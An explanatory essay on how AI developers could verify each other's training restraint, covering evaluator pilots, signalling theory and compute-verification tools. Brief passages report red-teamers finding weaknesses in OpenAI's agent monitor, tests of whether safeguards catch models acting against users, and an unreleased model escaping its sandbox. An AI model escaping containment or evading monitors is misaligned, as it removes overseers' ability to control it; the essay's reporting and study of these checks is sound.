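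Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Someone outside OpenAI's management therefore reads all the findings, but this may not reassure a rival much, because the committee is part of the foundation's own board.

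Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish results about it. That restriction would badly weaken a check on restraint. A developer that wanted to cheat could use a new model only internally to speed up its research, and an evaluator under these terms could not publish what it found.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but agreed that the pilots did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilots fulfil a different commitment, which it made under the White House accord, to work with outside evaluators. That is plausibly true, and a company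 may sensibly start small. Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly valuable.

By 4 December there was a more specific complaint from Apollo, that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. The limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo had insisted on what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential, and the right proved useful within three weeks. If Apollo cannot reach a finding, readers will at least know that limited access may be the reason.

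### Three dismissals and a disputed conversation

Evaluators learn much from employees, who may hesitate to speak if they fear losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

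The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A developer must be able to discipline employees who share secrets without permission, or it could never safely admit evaluators. But if employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator are safe, they will reasonably say less, even if every dismissal was justified. They need to know in advance what they may say. For example, a developer could let any employee answer an approved evaluator's questions about an agreed subject, and make the evaluator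 responsible for protecting the secrets.

Apollo's attestation rule addresses only part of this problem. It protects OpenAI from published rumours and mistakes, but it does not protect an employee whose statement the company won't confirm. An employee who knows that a "paused" cluster is still running would greatly help an evaluator, but would also have the most to fear.

### What a verdict gives a rival

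If Google DeepMind were deciding in December whether to match Anthropic's training delay, it could not use METR's report to check that the delay was real. The assessment ended a month before Amodei announced the delay, and it measured how fast Anthropic was moving rather than whether the company had kept to a limit. If anything, the report gives competitors a new reason to hurry, because the redactions covered Anthropic's methods but not the finding that the company had doubled its pace.

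OpenAI's four pilots would not show that a pause had happened, since they all concern how models behave and how well OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. These questions are important for the public, and the answers might show whether a pause was necessary.

There is still reason to think an evaluator could check a pause. METR saw enough data on training compute to confidently rule out faster compute growth as the explanation for the acceleration. An evaluator with similar access could probably obtain the schedules, chip records and interviews needed to confirm a pause. It could then publish a sentence such as "Anthropic started no pretraining run between these dates".

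The value of that sentence depends on how much the rival trusts the evaluator. In the earlier example of an imperfect inspection, a rival that began at 50% needed to become two thirds confident, and the inspection passed 90% of restrained developers and 30% of secret racers. Let *t* be the rival's probability that the evaluator is independent and competent. If it isn't, suppose that it passes everyone. A restrained developer then passes with probability 1 − 0.1*t*, and a racing one with probability 1 − 0.7*t*. A pass brings the rival to the threshold if the first figure is at least twice the second:

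1 − 0.1*t* ≥ 2(1 − 0.7*t*), that is, when *t* ≥ 0.77.

A rival that is only 50% sure of the evaluator would end up about 59% confident in the developer's restraint and would keep racing. With better access for the evaluator, the rival would need less trust in it. If a sound inspection passed 95% of restrained developers and only 5% of racers, the rival would need to be only about 54% sure of the evaluator. Even with a perfect inspection, the rival would need to be 50% sure, because a captured evaluator passes everyone regardless of its access.

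American competitors have some first-hand evidence of how METR works. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. METR's *Updates* lists both exercises, along with reviews and model evaluations for both companies. OpenAI therefore knows how METR behaves when it finds something embarrassing, and can infer how METR would treat Anthropic.

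Gyges doubts METR's independence mainly because of its social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. These ties are a good reason for stricter rules about who examines whom, but they don't show that METR's findings are biased, and METR's criticism of the February report is evidence against bias. METR also doesn't need a developer's fees to survive, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

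A rival may worry less about an evaluator's ties to the whole industry than about its ties to one company. If METR were equally friendly with Anthropic and OpenAI, its leniency would not obviously favour either. The public would have more reason to worry, because it would bear the consequences if both companies were unsafe and METR were too lenient to say so.

### A competitor in another country

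A Chinese developer would have less reason to trust METR. METR would probably never have worked inside its offices, and the developer might see an American nonprofit as too close to the US government. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September 2026. In 2024 METR advised the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that restricts exports of advanced chips to China, on rules for reporting AI models and computing clusters. Both activities are ordinary for a research group, but a foreign rival could easily take them as signs of close government ties. American companies would probably have similar doubts about a Chinese nonprofit that vouched for a laboratory in Beijing.

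By the calculation above, a Chinese developer that thought METR 60% likely to be independent and competent would be about 62% confident after a favourable verdict, which is below the threshold. If a second evaluator that it trusted equally reached the same verdict independently, its confidence would rise to about 72%, which could be enough. Each side could nominate one evaluator. The second verdict adds much less if both evaluators depend on the same records, because a developer that falsified its logs would deceive them both.

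An American developer might refuse to admit anyone nominated by a Chinese competitor, since that person could take secrets home. The two sides might accept an expert from a third country, or the foreign nominee might check METR's procedures without seeing Anthropic's records. The second option is safer but gives the foreign rival less assurance, because an evaluator can follow good procedures and still miss what the developer has hidden from it. An American nonprofit's verdict is therefore most useful between American companies. A pact that included China would need an evaluator that both sides helped choose.

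### Conditions for a useful verdict

Before an evaluator can give rivals a verdict, the developer, its rivals and the evaluator must agree on the question, which kinds of training count, the baseline and the deadline for the verdict. METR chose a question that matters for safety, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have asked a different one.

The evaluator then needs enough access to find a breach that the developer has not disclosed. An evaluator that sees only the documents a company selects has to assume the company is acting in good faith, which is what is in doubt. The evaluator should be able to choose which clusters to examine and which employees to interview. If the developer can refuse, the evaluator should be able to publish each refusal, as Transluce can.

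The developer may have a good reason to redact the evidence, but it should not be able to redact the verdict or delay it for long. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint was worthwhile as long as rivals discovered cheating within ten rounds. If a round is a week, an evaluator that finds a breach after six weeks leaves rivals enough time to respond. But if the developer can then hold up the report for another five weeks, rivals don't find out until week eleven, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A developer could reasonably get a few days to point out secrets and errors.

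When a developer withholds evidence, the evaluator must be able to disclose this, describe the missing material as far as it safely can, and explain whether it affected the conclusion. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be restrained or racing, and expects 20% of restrained developers and 70% of racing ones to withhold something crucial. If the evaluator can't mention withholding, the rival learns nothing from its silence. If it can, a report that nothing crucial is missing raises the rival's estimate of the probability of restraint from 50% to 73%, and a report that something crucial is missing lowers it to 22%. A restrained developer therefore has good reason to allow these disclosures and to withhold little.

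The same reasoning applies to leaving an evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents that they used internally. The companies could leave silently, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. These concessions may have helped bring four competitors into a voluntary pilot. In a pact about restraint, however, a silent exit would let a developer withdraw just before the evaluator exposed it, and rivals would not know that it had ever taken part. The evaluator should announce when its work starts and be free to announce if the developer ends it early.

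Independence requires more than refusing payment. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot, for example, looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols help with such commercial ties. A fixed term would help with Gyges' objection about revocable authority, because the developer could not remove an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. A fund shared by all the developers could pay for the work without making an evaluator depend on the company it was examining.

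Finally, an evaluator must be able to keep the secrets it sees. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that worked at every frontier developer would attract thieves, and its staff could accidentally carry ideas from one company to another. Using a separate team for each developer, working on that developer's own equipment, would reduce both risks but require more people than the two and a half METR could spare for Anthropic.

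## Whether restraint that nobody can check can reassure a rival

When Anthropic announced its training delay, no evaluator had publicly confirmed it, so rivals had to decide for themselves how much to trust it. A sceptic would give the announcement no weight, because a developer that was secretly racing would announce the same thing. Defenders of voluntary restraint can reply that people often rely on promises they cannot check, because the speaker has a reputation to lose or has already given something up. That is a fair reply, but reputation and sacrifice reassure a rival mainly when a breach would eventually be discovered, and the prospect of discovery is already a weak form of checking.

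### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. Such statements can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that she will keep left, the other has good reason to believe her because both want to avoid a collision. Cheap talk stops working when speakers gain from being believed regardless of what they intend to do.

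The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that some assurance games, including the one described earlier, have this problem. Suppose developer B tells developer A that it will hold back. If B means it, B wants A to hold back too, because B then gets 4 instead of 0. If B plans to race, it still wants A to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. B would make the announcement in either case, so A learns very little from it.

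A may still learn something, because some pretenders would rather keep quiet than tell a lie that could come out later.

### Signals that cost something

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an act can inform people when a statement cannot. In his example, some workers produce output worth 2 and others produce output worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers study, because they spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The others don't, because they would have to spend 1.5. Employers can then rely on the qualification, but only because education costs the two groups different amounts.

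The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea to trust between states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A reassuring gesture has to be small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it and large enough that an untrustworthy one will not. Kydd used this to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to attack the West would have needed those divisions. Western governments could also see the tanks leave, but nobody outside an AI company can see that it has refrained from training a model.

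Sincerity is also hard to signal because a pretender can gain more from being believed than a sincere developer can. In the assurance game, a sincere developer gets 4 if its rival believes it and 2 if both race, so it gains 2 from being believed. A pretender that would get 5 by racing alone gains 3. If a signal lowered either developer's payoff by 2.5, only the pretender would still benefit from sending it. A useful signal must therefore lower the pretender's payoff by much more than the sincere developer's, for example by 4 rather than 1.

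A real pause might meet that condition, because a sincere developer wants the time for safety work, while a pretender sees only a lost lead. But a pretender would announce a pause and keep training, giving up almost nothing, so a rival should count only the sacrifices it can see.

### How far the evidence moves a rival

Suppose a rival thinks it 50% likely that a developer is really pausing. It will hold back too if its confidence passes the assurance threshold of two thirds. Every real pauser announces its pause, and so do 80% of pretenders. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the rival's confidence to

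0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56.

The same calculation works for stronger evidence. The last column of the table shows how confident a rival would need to be beforehand for each kind of evidence to raise its confidence to the threshold.

| Evidence | Real pausers who would produce it | Pretenders who would | Confidence afterwards | Confidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | 100% | 80% | 56% | 62% |
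| Costly act | 100% | 40% | 71% | 44% |
| Passed audit | 95% | 20% | 83% | 30% |

On these numbers the sceptic is wrong, because a costly act can reassure a rival without an audit. An audit matters most when the rival is suspicious. A rival that starts with 35% confidence in the developer would still race after the costly act but would hold back after an audit.

The example assumes that the rival knows how often pretenders would copy each act, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that pretenders do not adapt. Once an act starts to persuade rivals, more pretenders have reason to copy it, and if more than half of them do, a rival that began at 50% will race. Real pausers must also be able to perform the act. If only 60% of them could, and 40% of pretenders copied it, that rival's confidence would reach only 60%. Finally, the figures measure confidence in the present pause, and a rival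 that believes in it may still doubt that it will last.

### What Patell and Guest conclude about states

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, Patell and Guest examine the signals the United States could use to reassure adversaries that might otherwise attack before American AI became overwhelming. The paper is not about a slowdown, and companies do not fear preventive war, but a company that wants to convince a rival of its restraint can choose from much the same signals.

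Patell and Guest sort these by when the cost falls, using a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its commitment | A public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
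| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its commitment | Assets held by a third party |

They prove that sunk costs cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones in their model. A restrained state will pay up to the cost of a war to avoid one. An aggressive state will pay more, because it also expects to dominate its adversary afterwards. If war would cost each state 5 and dominance is worth 10 to the aggressive state, the restrained state will pay up to 5 and the aggressive state up to 15. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs have a similar weakness.

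Tying hands can work even if it doesn't reveal a state's intentions, because a large enough penalty for breaking a promise makes even an aggressive state keep its word. Patell and Guest doubt that public promises carry such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary. There is also what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a country that had outgrown all others would have little to fear from other countries' disapproval. They also describe a type shift problem, in which leaders and their aims change, so evidence of good intentions goes out of date.

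A stronger option is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it very hard or impossible to break the commitment later. A country might build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. That would completely reassure an adversary who was sure of it. But the adversary would also have to be sure that no secret data centre was training a different system, so the strongest commitment on their list depends on verification.

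Their practical proposals are more modest. The United States could talk regularly with its adversaries, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes. They expect each measure to be inadequate alone, but think several together might be enough. They also discuss weapons that cannot be used for a first strike, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike, but consider both ideas far outside present policy.

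Patell and Guest conclude that a credible commitment is very difficult if adversaries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that adversaries are unsure of at least one of these, in which case reassurance only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. The same is true of AI companies, since a rival needs to be only two thirds confident.

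One of their speculative ideas might suit companies better than states. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the depositor breaks its word. For the United States, they suggest housing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them, while Americans kept using them remotely. A developer could do the same with chips or money. Suppose it would gain 1 by cheating while its rival held back. If the chance of detection is 25%, a deposit of more than 4 makes the expected loss larger than the gain. No deposit is large enough if cheating can't be detected. The deposit also deters cheating only until it is returned.

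Reputation is like such a deposit, since a company forfeits it only if someone finds out that it broke its promise. Reputation also protects rivals least when the stakes are highest, which is the power shift problem applied to a company. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected Amodei not to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust and gain very little, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence.

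### Anthropic's delay as a signal

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve alignment and tighten security for the model's weights. No incident had prompted it, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports other measures from the essay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens in recent months. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

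Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Anthropic did not name the delayed model or give a launch date, so rivals could not check the delay against a published schedule. METR had finished its assessment a month earlier. Anthropic had also released new models in September, in October and on 9 November, so rivals could still suspect that it was simply between training runs. They heard about the delay only at the end of the month in which the training was due to start.

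The announcement is slightly more believable because Amodei disclosed in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". A company that wanted to exaggerate its sacrifice would have had good reason to leave that out.

The visible commercial effects were mixed. Some customers dislike uncertainty about future models, and *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reported that the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down had worried some of them. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Other news may have moved the price, but a company that was only pretending to hold back would also make an announcement that investors reward. In September, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out that Amodei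 was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market debut. Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days after that debut. The announcement would have been riskier, and therefore a better signal, if Anthropic had made it while still asking investors for $81 billion.

The AI Futures Project's estimate, which Lifland reported, also suggests that the delay did little to slow the company's research. A company could lose some of its commercial lead by waiting six weeks and still postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days. The less a delay slows research, the easier it is for a company that is only pretending to favor restraint to make the same delay.

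Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods may be the larger concession if the company keeps to them. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt longer waits without guarantees from its competitors, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any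 chance of delay unconditionally.

A company would give up more by waiting longer, so a longer wait would be a stronger signal if rivals could see it. But a waiting period is even harder to observe than a training delay, because rivals would need to know which model the company's own researchers are using.

The delay would raise a rival's confidence from 50% to the two-thirds threshold only if the rival thought that fewer than half of pretenders would have gone as far as Anthropic visibly did. The staff transfers are the best reason to think so. A company racing in secret would not want to lose 100 specialists from the work, and many employees would know if the transfers had not happened. But rivals also had only Anthropic's word for the transfers. The announcement was probably more persuasive than a bare claim, though a cautious rival could reasonably have remained less than two-thirds confident.

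### Promises that outsiders could not enforce

Amodei also appeals to Anthropic's record, writing in his November essay that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision without outsiders noticing.

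A sacrifice that circumstances force on a company is poor evidence of its character. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Almost any company might have stopped after that. Yicai reports that OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to do safety work, at a real competitive disadvantage. If that is accurate, it counts in OpenAI's favour, but rivals heard of the pause two months later, too late to respond.

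Two older commitments give a better idea of how far a rival can rely on a promise that it cannot enforce.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. The promise did not specify how much the team would get each year, and nobody outside the company could check the allocation. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders learned of the shortfall ten months after the promise, mostly because people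 had left.

Anthropic changed its commitment publicly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to do this regardless of what competitors did. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry, and promised regular reports on risk. It explained the change by arguing, as it did again in June, that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

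Unlike OpenAI in Fortune's account, Anthropic deceived nobody, because it published the revision. But a rival that had made plans expecting the 2023 policy to last would still have been wrong, because Anthropic could rewrite its own promise. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. Rivals that looked only at its written commitments would have misjudged it both times.

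Broken promises damage a reputation faster than kept ones repair it. Suppose reliable developers keep 90% of their unenforceable promises and unreliable ones keep 50%. If a rival thinks a developer is 50% likely to be reliable, one broken promise will lower that estimate to 17%. The developer must then keep three promises in a row to raise it above 50% again. The rival must also be able to see whether the promises were kept, and for ten months rivals could not see whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

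### What rivals can see for themselves

Rivals can watch a developer without its cooperation, though each thing they can observe has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one.

Release dates are public, but they come too late to reassure a rival. If Anthropic starts pretraining a model in January, competitors will not see it for months, and even then they will not be able to easily tell a real pause from a training run that failed and was restarted.

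Data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimates their size and power from satellite images and building permits. Such estimates show roughly how much computing power a company could use, and a rival might notice a large undeclared site. But the estimates do not show what the chips are doing. A company that stops pretraining will normally use the same chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so the building looks just as busy. Idle chips would be more convincing, but chips are so expensive that even a sincere developer would hesitate to leave them unused.

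A rival can get some idea of a company's priorities from its hiring. Job advertisements are public, many employees list their roles online, and the leading companies recruit from one another. If more than 100 people at Anthropic have moved to safety and security work, a rival should gradually be able to see some of those changes. But it could not see whether those people still spent part of their week on their old projects.

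Leaks and whistleblowers are the most promising source, because employees know things that satellites can't detect. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and some of them would presumably object if their employer faked a pause. A rival can also learn something from employees' silence. Suppose 100 people would know that a six-week pause was a sham, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in that time. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is 63%. If nobody speaks up, a rival that initially gave the pause a 50% chance of being real can be 73% confident that it is, which is above the threshold.

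However, that confidence builds slowly. After one week of silence the rival would be only 54% confident, and it would not reach two thirds until the fifth week, when the pause was nearly over. It also depends heavily on how willing employees are to speak. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of speaking from 1% to 0.2%, six weeks of silence would raise the rival's confidence only to 55%.

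The number of people who know matters just as much. If a company could confine a secret training run to 20 people, each with a 1% chance of revealing it, six weeks of silence would again leave the rival at 55%. As AI does more of the work of training models, a company will need fewer employees to run a secret project, and rivals will learn less from those employees' silence.

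## What can be checked without giving away secrets

Competitors can count a developer's buildings from satellite images, but they cannot see what the chips inside are computing. The best evidence of restraint therefore has to come from the developer's own machines, which also hold its secrets. Since at least 2023, researchers have been designing ways to obtain this evidence without revealing the secrets. Some of their methods work today, and others need years of engineering. Nobody yet has a method for verifying limits on research, as opposed to training, that would satisfy a suspicious rival.

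### Counting operations

Training compute is the easiest quantity to check, because an examiner can work it out in two independent ways. The usual estimate for pretraining a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when training works out how to improve it. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

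6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other way starts from the hardware. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, 20,000 chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If the logs showed the same chips training for 70 days, the examiner would ask what the other half of the computation was for.

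A compute cap also needs a rule for counting parameters. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. For training on 20 trillion tokens, counting only the parameters used per token gives 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly the computation the chips would perform, while counting all of them gives 4.8 × 10^25.

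A developer can disclose its total training compute without revealing much else. A total of 2.4 × 10^25 operations could come from training a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or from training a smaller model on more data. A rival that learns only the total therefore can't tell how the developer balanced model size against the amount of data, or how it chose the data.

But the total also omits much of what makes a model capable, because the formula for pretraining does not count reinforcement learning. In this part of post-training, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

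Developers also spend computation on inference, which means running a finished model, and a model that reasons for longer often gives better answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that lawmakers were building their rules around pretraining scale just as companies turned to this kind of reasoning. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. The rapid gains of 2026 have made that suggestion outdated, but a rule about pretraining compute still does not cover inference.

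Better algorithms also weaken a compute cap. If developers learn to get twice as much from each operation every year, after two years a run under the same cap will match one that would take four times the cap today. A developer can therefore prove that it kept to the cap and still be advancing quickly.

### Records that an inspector can test

A declared total is only a claim until someone connects it to the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this that much of the later work builds on. It has three parts:

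1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it arrived at those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock in secret.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than all of them. If a training run occupies 2% of the chips, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. For a run on 0.1% of the chips, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, so larger runs can be caught with smaller samples. The inspector learns whether the weights on a chip came from a declared run that obeyed the rules. Shavit's design is meant to keep the models, the data and the training settings confidential, and it does not affect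 consumer devices.

The second part is technically the hardest, because a developer must convince someone that a particular training run produced a particular set of weights. One approach is to repeat some of the training. If the developer saved its model at 1,000 points during the run, an inspector can start from one saved version, train on the recorded data, and see whether the result matches the next. Repeating ten of these steps takes 1% of the original computation. If a fifth of the steps were false, the inspector would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

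Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) extended this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* to "proof of training data", their term for any procedure that convinces a checker which data produced a model. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In another, the checker can test whether a passage was in the data because a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to deceive them, including every attack known from earlier research on the problem.

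Such a proof could show how much data and compute went into a model, and whether the developer had used a particular harmful source. It protects secrets less well, because whoever repeats the training needs the data and the saved weights. An embedded evaluator could repeat the training, or it could be done on a sealed computer, but no developer would give the data and weights to a competitor.

A much simpler tool, the cryptographic commitment, already works and costs almost nothing. It is a short string of characters that serves as a document's fingerprint. The string reveals nothing about the document, but anyone who later sees both can confirm that they match. If Anthropic had published the fingerprint of its training schedule in October, an evaluator could have confirmed in December that the company had not rewritten the schedule to make its delay look longer. The fingerprint would not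 show that Anthropic had meant to follow the schedule, so the evaluator would still need to look at preparations for the run.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can already show which software they are running. In a technique called confidential computing, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checker elsewhere can then confirm the signature and learn which program ran without seeing the data it processed. The page for *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting of researchers who work on verifying AI development, notes that modern processors and some AI chips have this feature, which can prove that nobody has tampered with the code.

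*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes a complete inspection system based on this idea. The system is designed for governments, but two companies could use the same steps.

1. As the developer's data centre works, its hardware produces fingerprints of the code, weights and data it handles.
2. The developer sends the underlying material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and inspect.
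3. Software there confirms that the material matches the fingerprints.
4. The software then runs tests on it, such as whether a training run exceeded a cap. The checker can keep some of its tests secret from the developer.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Harack and colleagues don't expect this to work perfectly. If it did, an inspection could be thorough without exposing anything else, and transparency would no longer conflict with security. But both sides would have to inspect all the hardware, monitor it continuously and protect the neutral site against the best attackers in the world.

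Trusting the chips is also difficult, because nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. An American developer would have to rely on Huawei's chips for evidence about a Chinese rival, and the Chinese developer on NVIDIA's. Harack and colleagues suggest that, for the first step, separate devices in the data centre's network take the fingerprints instead. These devices can use older manufacturing methods, so the two sides could make them together or test them thoroughly. They might need as little as several months of focused work, whereas a new feature in AI chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's stock. But nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install the network devices at scale.

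### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Its security rests on mathematics, so the checker doesn't need to trust a chip manufacturer. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large AI models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) describes a faster system, FlashProve, and suggests that it could help verify compliance with pacing requirements.

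FlashProve lets a company that runs a model prove that a particular reply came from that model. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. After the model replies to a request, the company computes a proof that those weights produced the reply, and the user checks the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to make and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

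Proving every reply would add about 70 times the cost of running the model, which no company could afford. Random checks are more realistic, since proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7%. FlashProve makes its proofs after the replies, so a checker could choose which replies to test after the company had sent them.

Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system is a prototype and can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request. The team also proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so a person still has to compare them. This gap is modest by the standards of most security software, but a rival with a great deal at stake would want it closed.

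Two of the uses Razzaq lists bear directly on restraint. Regulators could confirm that chips are answering requests, which is evidence that they are not training a new model, and they could check that a company runs only approved models. The second use suits waiting periods, since a developer that had promised not to use its newest model internally for 14 days could prove that replies to its researchers came from an older one. Developers also have their own reason to adopt the technique, because it would reveal whether an insider or an attacker had tampered with a model's output.

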